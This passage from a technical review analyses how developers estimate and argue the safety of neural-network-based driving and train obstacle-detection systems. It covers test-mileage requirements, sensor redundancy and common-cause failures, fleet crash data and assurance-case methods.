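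Robustness also needs a different definition for networks that output a steering angle. A classifier is locally robust if it gives every nearby image the same label, but a steering angle can change slightly with every image and still be right. Limiting the size of the change would not be enough, since a steady error of 1 degree can take a car out of its lane. The results with side cameras suggest requiring the car to recover from disturbances instead. For example, if a gust of wind pushes the car half a metre sideways, the car might have to return to within 20 cm of the lane's centre in three seconds. Developers could test this in rain, glare and darkness, but only with the network in control of the car. To link this requirement to the accident target, they would need to know how often such gusts occur and what share of failed recoveries end in a collision.

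## Estimating system risk from test drives, fleet data and component data

The developer of an end-to-end driving network can show its safety only by testing the whole vehicle, which soon requires more driving than anyone can do before release. If the vehicle has separate components, the developer can measure each one and calculate the overall risk from the results. This takes far less data, but the calculated risk depends on how often components fail at the same time. Driverless fleets have now also produced accident records.

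### How much driving a target demands

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of driving T hours without one is then e^(−λT). A vehicle whose true rate is exactly the permitted limit, λ₀, could still get through a test without a failure by luck. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that this would happen only one time in twenty:

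e^(−λ₀T) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 ÷ λ₀ ≈ 3 ÷ λ₀

The same formula works for encounters in place of hours, as long as λ₀ is a small probability per encounter.

For the European Union's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the test requires 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 1.2 billion kilometres at 40 km/h. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years. If one death occurs, the total rises to 47 million hours. Even a car with half the permitted death rate would pass the 30-million-hour test only 22 per cent of the time.

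*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument well known for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95 per cent confidence that an autonomous car matches that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

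Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20 per cent improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 55 fatal accidents and the safer fleet about 44. A count of 44 varies by chance with a standard deviation of 6.6, so the difference of 11 is only just large enough for 95 per cent confidence. The 2020 paper criticises such estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

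Bishop (2016) suggested counting all crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are far more frequent, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list. He read from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from becoming fatal. But inferring a death rate from a crash rate assumes that automated cars' crashes are as deadly as those of human drivers, and automated cars may crash in different ways.

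The argument is older than driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered what a long run without failures says about the future. If a system has run for t hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about its failure rate, then

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t ÷ (t + s)

After 10 million hours without a failure, the chance of another 10 million failure-free hours is therefore one half. Claiming much more than this requires strong evidence from other sources, such as the design. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and concluded that even together they could not validate the most demanding targets for complex software.

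Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also found that models predicting reliability from the rate at which engineers find and remove faults do not avoid the need for excessive testing.

### When the software changes

A total of test miles is useful only if the vehicle stays the same, and developers retrain their networks often. An update that removes some errors can introduce others. For example, when Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, it became better in noise but worse in synthetic fog, so miles driven in fog with the old network would have overstated the new one's performance.

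Even a small chance that an update is dangerous can raise the estimated risk to a strict limit. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that an update has made nothing worse, but see a 1 per cent chance that it will cause a death every 100,000 hours. That chance alone adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, to the estimated risk, which equals the whole European limit. After 300,000 hours without a death, they could largely rule out such a severe fault, but ruling out one that merely doubles the death rate would take millions of hours.

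Developers can avoid repeating some tests by replaying recorded sensor data. Werling and colleagues store the data from their test-track experiments and run each new software version on it. This works well for measuring the distance at which a detector first finds an obstacle, but less well for testing steering, since a car that steers differently would have recorded different images. Werling and colleagues also consider data from cars with older sensors useful for describing traffic but insufficient for predicting how a new system will perform.

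### From hazard scenarios to a failure budget

Werling and colleagues call the demand for endless test driving the "approval trap". They describe a BMW system that works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. To avoid the trap, its developers estimated the risk separately for each *hazard scenario*, a traffic situation in which the wrong behaviour could hurt someone, and added up the results. Werling and colleagues warn that they made their examples somewhat less realistic for clarity, so the numbers below do not describe the production car.

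The target is a positive risk balance. In the example, accident statistics show 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in 10⁹ hours of manual driving, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The system's rate must be lower than this by a chosen safety factor. Crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count toward the system's rate.

For each scenario, the developers can accept the risk, change the product, or write a safety requirement and design the system to meet it. They can accept the risk of a tree falling between the car and the one in front. This happens about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour and causes a severe injury one time in ten, so it adds only 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour. They can change the product by leaving out automatic lane changes if the sensors could not make them safe enough.

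A partly blocked lane calls for a requirement. Another car has stopped between two lanes, the vehicle in front steers around it, and the automated car has to brake. Data from customers' cars put this at once every 50 hours. If the car did not react, it would always collide, and one collision in ten would be fatal. Werling and colleagues allow 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, so the permitted probability p of failing to react follows from

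0.02 × p × 0.1 ≤ 10⁻⁹

and is 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 encounter in 2 million. By the zero-failure formula, showing this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take 6 million staged encounters.

### Why a vote needs less data

The developers therefore use the two-out-of-three vote between camera, lidar and radar. Each sensor has its own neural network and its own check of the safe distance. A mistake by one sensor then can't prevent a necessary stop or cause an unnecessary one.

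If a sensor misses m obstacles in n encounters, Werling and colleagues estimate its failure probability as

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This is the average of all possible failure probabilities, weighted by how well each fits the result. It avoids the conclusion that a sensor with no misses can never fail. For the sensors with 0, 1 and 2 misses in 1,000 encounters, the formula gives p₁, p₂ and p₃, which the paper prints ten times too small in one passage. If the sensors fail independently, the vote fails with probability

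p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the sensors separately takes about a hundredth of the encounters needed to get the same estimate by testing the complete system. Both methods estimate an average, not an upper limit. By a rough recalculation, the 95 per cent upper limit for the vote is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and a test of the complete system would also need about 100,000 encounters to support it.

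The estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is still 22 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ permitted for the blocked lane. With three equally good sensors, each could miss at most 1 obstacle in about 2,450 to meet that limit, which is a testable requirement for a neural network. The developer has derived this requirement from a death rate, but only by assuming that the sensors fail independently.

### When the sensors fail together

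Suppose that a common cause makes at least two sensors miss the obstacle in a fraction c of encounters. The vote then fails with a probability of about c + 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The table adds such a cause to BMW's example. Its last column shows how many encounters, all without a joint miss, would be needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cause is rarer than c.

| How often the shared cause occurs | Vote's failure probability | Chance that 1,000 encounters include none | Encounters needed to rule it out |
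| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | | |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 37% | 3,000 |

A cause that occurs once in 100,000 encounters would nearly double the failure probability, and ruling it out by experiment takes more encounters than testing the complete system would. Separate tests therefore need fewer encounters only if independence is assumed. Butler and Finelli had made this point about software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They wrote that when the reliability target is very high, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experiments.

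A shared cause can make the vote fail more often even if it only partly degrades the sensors. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters take place at night in heavy rain, where the three sensors miss 5, 10 and 15 per cent of obstacles, but their average miss rates across all encounters stay the same as before. Suppose also that their misses in the rain are independent of one another. The vote then fails in 2.6 per cent of the rainy encounters, which gives an overall failure rate of 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, or 24 times the original estimate.

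Werling and colleagues consider it essential to model such dependence. For example, radar and lidar can both have trouble telling a stationary object from the background, and rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. They therefore measure the sensors separately in each scenario. When they find a shared cause, they divide the data by that cause and calculate a failure probability for each part, as in the rain example.

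Werling and colleagues assume that complete misses without a known shared cause are independent. To support this assumption, they use three different physical principles and train the networks on separately collected data. These measures make shared failures less likely, but they don't establish how rare the remaining ones are. Werling and colleagues mention standard models for dependent failures but note that the failures are too rare to estimate the models' parameters easily.

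### From detection distance to injuries

A sensor that detects an obstacle late may still do so in time to prevent the worst outcome. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor first locates the obstacle accurately enough, rather than just a hit or a miss. They then look for the conditions that change this distance.

Their example varies four of them: how far the stopped car sticks out, its angle, the automated car's speed and the rain. A first set of 100 test-track runs changes one condition at a time and shows no significant effect of the angle. A second set of 96 runs covers all 16 combinations of high and low values and does show one. The data come from a formula that Werling and colleagues chose, in which the angle has no effect at low speed and a large one at high speed. The first set missed this effect because it varied the angle only at low speed. A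 robustness test that adds fog, glare and dirt to images one at a time could miss a dangerous combination in the same way.

The measured distances go into a *Bayesian network*, a model that specifies which quantities directly influence which others. A computer draws random encounters from it, each with a speed, an angle, three detection distances and so on, and calculates whether the car stops in time. For a car that starts at speed v₀ and begins to brake at distance d from the obstacle, with a deceleration a of 7 m/s², the collision speed is

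v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

For example, a car travelling at 60 km/h might have sensors that detect an obstacle at 40, 25 and 10 metres. The second request for braking comes at 25 metres. If the system takes half a second to react, the car begins to brake at 16.7 metres and hits the obstacle at 24 km/h. A model based on real accidents then converts the collision speed into a probability of injury. This calculation includes rain and viewing angle, through their measured effect on detection distance, but not small changes to pixel values.

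In 100,000 simulated encounters with the blocked lane, the average probability of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the rate for human drivers across all scenarios. The published margin of error, about a fifth of the result, covers only random variation between simulations, not mistakes in the model.

If the simulation used the sensor estimates above, the vote missed the obstacle completely in 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Even if every such miss had caused severe injury, these misses would account for only a fifth of the total risk. Most of the risk must then have come from obstacles that the sensors found too late, and a requirement on the share of obstacles found would not have limited these delays.

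A *sensitivity analysis* examines which inputs contribute most to the risk. In this case, the main contributor was the car's speed, since at higher speed the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car needed longer to stop. Werling and colleagues considered having the car react to the first sensor readings without waiting for confirmation, but this would have caused too much false braking. Lowering the top speed would have made the system unavailable too often. They noticed that cars block the lane mainly when the neighbouring lane is congested, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it. They chose the limit to bring the risk within budget, but they don't report the resulting risk.

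The developers solved the problem without improving any neural network. How well a network must perform to meet a target death rate therefore depends on how the car drives, and a requirement that engineers derive early in a project can change if they later change the car's driving behavior.

After release, BMW's staff look for signs that the model was wrong. They examine every case where a car stops itself because the driver has not taken over. If these stops cluster on a stretch of road, the company can switch the system off there. Werling and colleagues report that the system is performing as expected but give no accident or failure rates.

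### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) rely even more heavily on independence in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They designed obstacle detection for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. The system must not fail to report an obstacle more than 10⁻⁷ times per hour. They justify this limit partly on the grounds that a freight train puts fewer people at risk than a passenger train.

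The system has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and the module reports an obstacle if either channel detects one. The train brakes unless all three modules report that the track is clear. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. They chose this figure in the light of published error rates, which suggested that no current channel would get below 2 per cent. The rest is multiplication. A module misses 0.04², or 0.16 per cent, of obstacles, and the train encounters an obstacle or degraded images twice a day, so

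2/24 × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ missed obstacles per hour

This is about 300 times below the limit. The paper gives a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its own inputs yield 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the final result.

A weakness shared by all six channels could greatly affect the estimated system risk. For example, all six might miss a dark object that blends into the track at dusk. At two obstacles a day, the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows such a joint miss about once in 830,000 obstacles. Showing by experiment that joint misses are this rare would take 2.5 million obstacles.

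Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence that needs less data. For each image, they determine which pixels led each of a module's two channels to its decision. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Channels that look at different pixels could still both miss a dark object. And because good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, the test might find them related even if their misses were independent. The test also compares only the two channels within a module, while the final step multiplies the failure probabilities of three modules. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the modules fail independently because they have different training and different software.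 In fog and snow, they expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become useless, so that the train stops.

They also propose a way to find types of obstacle that a network has never learned to recognise. They sort the images it labels as obstacles into classes, draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared, and calculate how many more draws would reveal an overlooked type. They prefer this to plain sampling, which needs very many images to estimate a small error probability. But a type that makes up a share p of all obstacles is absent from n random images with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so finding it with 95 per cent confidence still takes about 3 ÷ p images.

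Their procedure uses robustness only as a preliminary check, which does not enter into the failure rate calculation. They advise developers to look for adversarial examples before running the long statistical test. An example is two similar vehicles on a level crossing, only one of which the network recognises. A network that fails the statistical test has to be retrained and tested again, so checking robustness early can save a lot of work.

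Because any one of the six channels can stop the train, the design also leads to more unnecessary stops, which the calculation leaves out. If each channel raised one false alarm per 100 hours, independently of the others, the train would stop unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

### What a driverless fleet has recorded

One company, Waymo, is now approaching the number of miles that the zero-failure formula requires. Its driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Even if no one had died in those 200 million miles, they would support only the claim that the death rate is below 1.5 per 100 million miles, a limit higher than the rate of 1.09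 that Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers.

Injuries are frequent enough for a comparison with human drivers. The table below shows the reductions Waymo publishes. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected | Crashes that occurred, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 185 |
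| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 78 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93% | 87 | 7 |
| Cyclist injured | 86% | 56 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist injured | 82% | 36 | 8 |

The first row is based on about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because such a small count can vary a lot by chance, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent. That is still a large improvement, unless the comparison with human drivers is badly wrong.

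The choice of comparison can greatly affect how safe a fleet appears. According to an analysis published by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, the death rate per mile on rural local roads in 2013 was 6.6 times that on urban interstates. A fleet that drives only in cities would look good against a national average even if it drove no better than human drivers in the same cities.

Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than human drivers. Compared with people driving new cars with modern assistance systems, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries but only 55 per cent fewer crashes reported to the police, so the size of the improvement also depends on what researchers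 count. Waymo employees helped write these studies, so none of the figures is fully independent of the company, although the insurance claims came from outsiders seeking compensation.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of the remaining crashes shrinks. In Waymo's data over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, so the remaining crashes are a different mix from those of human drivers. This weakens Bishop's shortcut, because the share of crashes that kill someone may also have changed.

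### One crash rate and many possible causes

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a fleet's neural networks are good, because the rate also depends on where the fleet drives. Suppose one operator runs the driverless shuttle with a detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. A second operator uses a detector that misses 1 in 100, but only on streets where its shuttles have to brake for a pedestrian a tenth as often. The two operators would have the same collision rate. If the second operator moved to the first operator's streets, its collision rate would rise tenfold, and its accident record would not have revealed that risk.

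A driverless taxi has several kinds of sensor, is never drunk and may drive more slowly or take a safer route than a human driver would. Any of these differences could account for part of Waymo's result, and the crash rate doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't measure a network's robust accuracy, which could be poor even in a fleet with an excellent record. The record combines miles from several years and many software versions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one version.

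A high crash rate is equally hard to trace to a component. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the route-planning part of Autoware, a freely available driving program, in simulated traffic. The planner received the true positions of all road users and states of the traffic lights, so there were no perception errors. It still crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for human drivers, and no requirement on a perception neural network could have prevented those crashes.

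To learn how much the detector contributes to system risk, an operator has to record more than crashes. It could count how often the camera misses a pedestrian that the lidar finds, and record the distance, the weather and whether the car still braked in time. Such misses are frequent enough to measure within weeks, and would help the operator estimate how often the detector errs and how often something else prevents the collision. The count would omit pedestrians that both sensors miss, who are the ones the car is most likely to hit.

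## Safety arguments when robustness evidence gives no failure rate

Component tests, test drives and accident records produce rates that engineers can use in calculations. Developers also collect evidence that produces no rate, such as proofs about small pixel changes and scores under synthetic fog. They usually present both kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Research groups disagree about what evidence without a rate may contribute to this argument.

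### Removing a doubt without giving a rate

An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "the shuttle's detector finds pedestrians reliably enough". Engineers split it into smaller claims until evidence, such as a test report, supports each one. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions and evidence, so that a reviewer can see which claim each test supports.

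Robustness evidence that gives no failure rate can still remove a specific doubt. Suppose a reviewer worries that camera noise makes a detector miss pedestrians. If the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness step, and a verifier proves that changing every pixel by up to 8 steps never affects the detector's result on a set of images, the reviewer can rule out noise as a cause of errors on those images. The miss rate remains unknown, because the detector may miss people in fog or on other images.

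Developers can score progress in a safety argument by counting the doubts they have eliminated. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) describes a method by Goodenough and others that calls every reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. If developers eliminate three of five defeaters, their confidence is 3/5, which does not mean a probability of 60 per cent. The score also depends on how finely the doubts are divided. If a developer splits an eliminated doubt about noise into five, one for each light level, the score rises to 7/9 without any new evidence.

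### A separate branch for development work

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues separate evidence that gives a failure rate from evidence that does not. They use one branch of their assurance case to argue that the network meets a target failure probability, which they assume engineers have already derived from the system's risk acceptance criterion, for example with a fault tree. They use the other branch to argue that developers have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

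Building and analysing a network can remove faults but does not show how often the remaining faults will cause failures. Kläs and colleagues therefore use these activities only in the branch on reasonable practicability, and base the target branch on specification, final testing and operation. They do not discuss robustness training, but it is part of building the network, so it would not count towards the target. Nobody would need to set a threshold for robust accuracy. Developers would instead keep applying a measure as long as it brought a reasonable improvement for its cost.

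The network has to satisfy both branches. A sign detector may be as good as current technology reasonably allows and still miss too many stop signs. The target can also be too lenient. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning that protects operators from a very small, previously unaddressed risk. Even an unreliable warning is better than none, so the permitted failure probability could be high. The branch on reasonable practicability would then require developers to do better than the target if they can do so at reasonable cost.

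This stopping rule is hard to apply because the benefit is hard to measure. If robust accuracy levels off at 70 per cent, the risk may not have, and adversarial training can even increase errors on low-contrast images. Developers would do better to count missed signs. If two months of adversarial training would cut the misses from 20 to 19 in 10,000, while two weeks of collecting fog images would cut them to 12, collecting the images would be the better use of time, whatever happened to robust accuracy.

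### Adding up the ways to fail

For the target branch, Kläs and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence in one formula. Their example is a network that tells a car whether an image shows a stop sign. A dangerous failure occurs if the network overlooks a sign and nothing marks its answer as uncertain. The probability of such a failure may be at most 0.002, and developers must show this with 99.99 per cent confidence. In slightly simplified notation,

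p(failure) ≤ p(test) × (1 − p(outside) − p(caught)) + p(outside) × (1 − p(noticed))

- p(test) is the upper limit on the network's failure rate in testing.
- p(outside) is the probability that the car uses the network outside its operational design domain.
- p(caught) is the share of the network's failures within the domain that a monitor flags during operation.
- p(noticed) is the share of uses outside the domain that the car detects.

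Kläs and colleagues assume that the network always fails outside its domain, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it.

If testing is the only evidence, the network must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop signs. The limit is below 200 to leave a margin for chance. But the network is designed for Germany, and the car may cross into France or meet a new sign design. Kläs and colleagues estimate the probability of such use at 0.0005, based on fleet data and expert judgement.

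Other evidence relaxes the requirement. In the example, the monitor flags 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5 per cent, but the sample supports a claim of only 30 per cent with the required confidence. Satellite positioning also reveals when the car has left Germany. If half of the uses outside the domain are outside Germany, and the car detects these 99 per cent of the time, p(noticed) is 0.495.

| Evidence in the argument | Permitted failure rate in testing | The same, if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong |
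| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Adding use outside the domain | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Adding the monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Adding satellite positioning | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

The last column allows for labelling mistakes in the test images. Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a real failure, so one wrong label in 1,000 accounts for half of the 0.002. If the developer relied on testing alone, the tests would have to show fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. They include label errors in the calculation because, in their experience, making the labels accurate enough to ignore these errors would usually cost far more than is reasonably practicable.

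Unlike multiplying the failure rates of separate sensors, the formula doesn't require developers to assume that the monitor and the network fail independently, because they measure p(caught) on the network's own failures. (The formula slightly overstates the monitor's benefit because it applies p(caught) even to uses outside the domain, but the error is less than one in a million here.) The formula still gives a probability per image, so developers would need to know how misses cluster to calculate how many signs the car overlooks.

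If a regulator made the target ten times stricter, every permitted rate would change. Undetected use outside the domain alone contributes about 0.00025, which would exceed the new limit of 0.0002. The developer would have to make such use rarer or easier to detect before any network could be accurate enough.

The formula includes no robustness score. Kläs and colleagues also leave out advanced detectors of unfamiliar images, although they recommend using them as a last line of defence. Developers have no representative sample of unfamiliar images, so they cannot measure what share such a detector finds. By the same reasoning, a robustness score would have to be left out until someone could show how many failures the measured robustness prevents.

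### Contracts and broken assumptions

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives robustness a part in the argument about the target itself. He wrote the paper at another Fraunhofer institute, for cognitive systems, in Munich. He starts from an *assume-guarantee contract*, which specifies what a component must do under stated assumptions:

for every input i, if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true

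A is the set of assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the system, M(i) is the component's output, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. For a pedestrian detector, A might be daylight and a working camera, and G might be that the detector finds every pedestrian within a critical distance at least once in any five images. A guarantee can cover a sequence of images, so unlike an average error rate, it can limit consecutive misses.

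Nobody can prove such a contract for every possible input. Burton therefore requires only that the guarantee hold often enough when the assumptions do:

P(G is true, given that A is true) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, and the probability depends on the operational profile. Burton points out that nobody can know this profile perfectly for a system as complex as an automated car, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

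The inequality limits failures only when the assumptions hold. Suppose AC is 0.999, the assumptions exclude fog, and the detector exactly meets the criterion in other weather but misses everyone in fog. In a town with fog 1 per cent of the time, the overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the 0.1 per cent that the criterion seems to allow. Burton notes that developers need further arguments to show that the assumptions hold in operation, but does not develop those arguments.

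Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, add a *resilience claim* about what happens when an assumption fails. The overall probability of safe behaviour is then

P(safe) = P(A) × P(safe, given A) + P(not A) × P(safe, given not A)

One example is a motorway system that must return control to the driver at construction signs. The network recognises 98 per cent of these signs when the camera works within its specified limits. The resilience claim is that a monitor detects when the camera is outside those limits and switches the system off. If the camera is within its limits 99 per cent of the time and the monitor succeeds in 90 per cent of the remaining cases, the system behaves safely with a probability of 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 97.9 per cent. It fails at about 1 sign in 48, almost always because the network misses a sign in normal conditions, so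 a better monitor would barely reduce the failure rate.

### Where robustness enters the causal model

Burton's causal model traces a failure to its origins. Limited training data, for example, can leave a network with an *insufficiency*, such as sensitivity to small changes in its input. Certain inputs trigger the insufficiency and cause an error. If later checks don't correct the error, it can lead to an unsafe action.

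Developers can gather evidence about each of these steps. They can measure the failure rate directly, test for particular insufficiencies, measure how many errors the later checks catch, and change the design or the training data to prevent insufficiencies. Burton expects them to repeat this cycle until the argument is convincing. For some applications, he writes, they may first have to restrict where the system operates.

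One entry in his table for a pedestrian detector covers pedestrians missed because the detector lacks robustness. During design, developers use adversarial training and assess it by testing the detector's resistance to attacks and other perturbations. During operation, they use a robustness certificate and assess it by the size of the change it covers. Each measured property has a *validation target*. If the evidence meets all the targets, developers infer that the failure rate is acceptable.

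Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible. Developers must argue that each property they measure clearly correlates with dangerous failures. For a validation target of 70 per cent robust accuracy, they would have to show how the miss rate changes as robust accuracy rises. Benchmark experiments support such a relationship for random noise, but much less for weather. The table has no numerical targets, and Burton gives no formula for setting them.

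He writes that safety researchers have described how to structure arguments but have not defined in detail what evidence they need, and that machine-learning researchers have improved individual properties without making clear whether this will lead to acceptable safety. He asks anyone who presents a new method to show how it affects the overall rate of dangerous failures as well as the property it targets.

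### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Burton try to measure how much a weakness in the evidence should reduce confidence. They use *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures in a test,

b = r ÷ (r + s + 2), d = s ÷ (r + s + 2), u = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The 2 is a convention. It makes uncertainty complete when there are no data and reduces it as data accumulate. If the test result depends on something else, such as the quality of the test set, Herd and Burton discount the opinion by their belief t in that other thing:

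b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′

An invented example shows the effect. A detector must find at least 95 per cent of pedestrians, and the developer wants to be 95 per cent sure that it does. In 98 independent test encounters, it misses nobody. Belief is therefore 0.98, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.02. When a test has no misses, the probability that the true detection rate is at least 95 per cent is

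1 − 0.95^(r + 1)

For 98 successes this is 99.4 per cent, which is more than enough.

But if the test covered only nine of the ten combinations of weather and light in the operational design domain, t is 0.9, belief falls to 0.882 and uncertainty rises to 0.118. This opinion is equivalent to 2 × 0.882 ÷ 0.118, or about 15, successes, so the 98 encounters now count as only 15. The probability that the detector meets its target falls to 56 per cent, which leaves the target unproven even though the detector found every pedestrian in the test.

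More testing in the same nine combinations would hardly help, so the developer has to test the tenth. However many encounters the developer adds in the nine, they can never count as more than 2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 18, which gives a probability of 62 per cent.

That is a sensible warning, but the size of the discount is hard to justify because it would be the same whether the missing combination occurred on one drive in 1,000 or on every second drive. In the formula by Kläs and colleagues, by contrast, a condition that occurs on one drive in 1,000 would add at most 0.001 to the failure probability. Strict targets make the problem worse. To show a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need a t of at least 0.9993, even with unlimited testing. It is hard to see how anyone could support such a precise judgement.

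Herd and Burton apply the method to a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98 per cent. They reduce this figure to account for calibration (how well the network's confidence matches its actual accuracy) and conclude that developers should assume at most 94 per cent. If the test set covers only 90 per cent of the combinations of conditions, the lower limit falls to 70 per cent.

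Herd and Burton report a 95 per cent interval of 0.956 to 0.991 before any discount, but their counts give that range for a 99 per cent interval. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.962 to 0.989, so the mistake makes their result more cautious. Their discount for calibration is also hard to defend. They argue that poor calibration can cause misclassifications, but the 10 missed signs already include any misclassifications on the test images. They acknowledge that experiments still have to show how well the method captures the real statistical uncertainty.

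They also suggest that evidence of robustness could reduce the uncertainty in an accuracy figure, but leave this to future work. It would need care, because if a developer with 480 test results counted 480 robustness proofs as tests on new signs, the uncertainty would halve even though nobody had tested the network on any new signs.

Three papers from 2026 continue this line of work. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* addresses how confidence changes after a system enters service. *CUBICS* estimates a component's performance separately for different situations, which could reveal poor results in rain that a good average would hide. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* works towards consistent rules for combining confidence across a whole argument. Operational data could correct a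 poor choice of t, but only if failures are frequent enough to observe.

### Requirements with a written justification

The University of York published AMLAS, its guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, in 2021. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi et al., 2025) describes the method, using an object detector for automated driving as an example, and reports that it has been used in health care, cars and aerospace.

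AMLAS has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, developers produce evidence and the part of the argument that it supports. In the second stage, they translate the system's safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements for the network, and justify why meeting these is enough. AMLAS does not prescribe a formula or a threshold, so they can base the justification on a fault tree, a simulation or expert review. The pedestrian-crossing requirements could therefore include a limit on missed frames but no number for robustness.

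Kläs and colleagues find AMLAS incomplete in two respects. First, it requires developers to justify and document shortcomings in their data but gives them no way to estimate how those shortcomings affect the failure rate. If one label in 1,000 in a test set is wrong, for example, developers following AMLAS would record the wrong labels and explain why they are acceptable, whereas in the calculation by Kläs and colleagues they use up half of the 0.002. Second, developers following AMLAS treat testing and monitoring during operation as separate activities, without showing how the two together achieve a quantitative target.

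A written justification makes it easier for reviewers to find a weak step. In the York study of lane markings, for example, Shahbeigi and colleagues published both the limit from their error model and the looser final requirement, so readers can see where the derivation stops.

### Whether the structure hides the missing number

A diagram can make a safety argument look more complete than it is. Suppose the shuttle's developer raises the detector's robust accuracy from 40 to 70 per cent and enters the result as evidence for the claim "the detector is sufficiently robust". Every claim in the diagram now has evidence, but nobody knows whether the shuttle will hit fewer people. The argument might still count as valid under the American standard UL 4600. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, the standard's test is whether valid evidence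 supports every claim.

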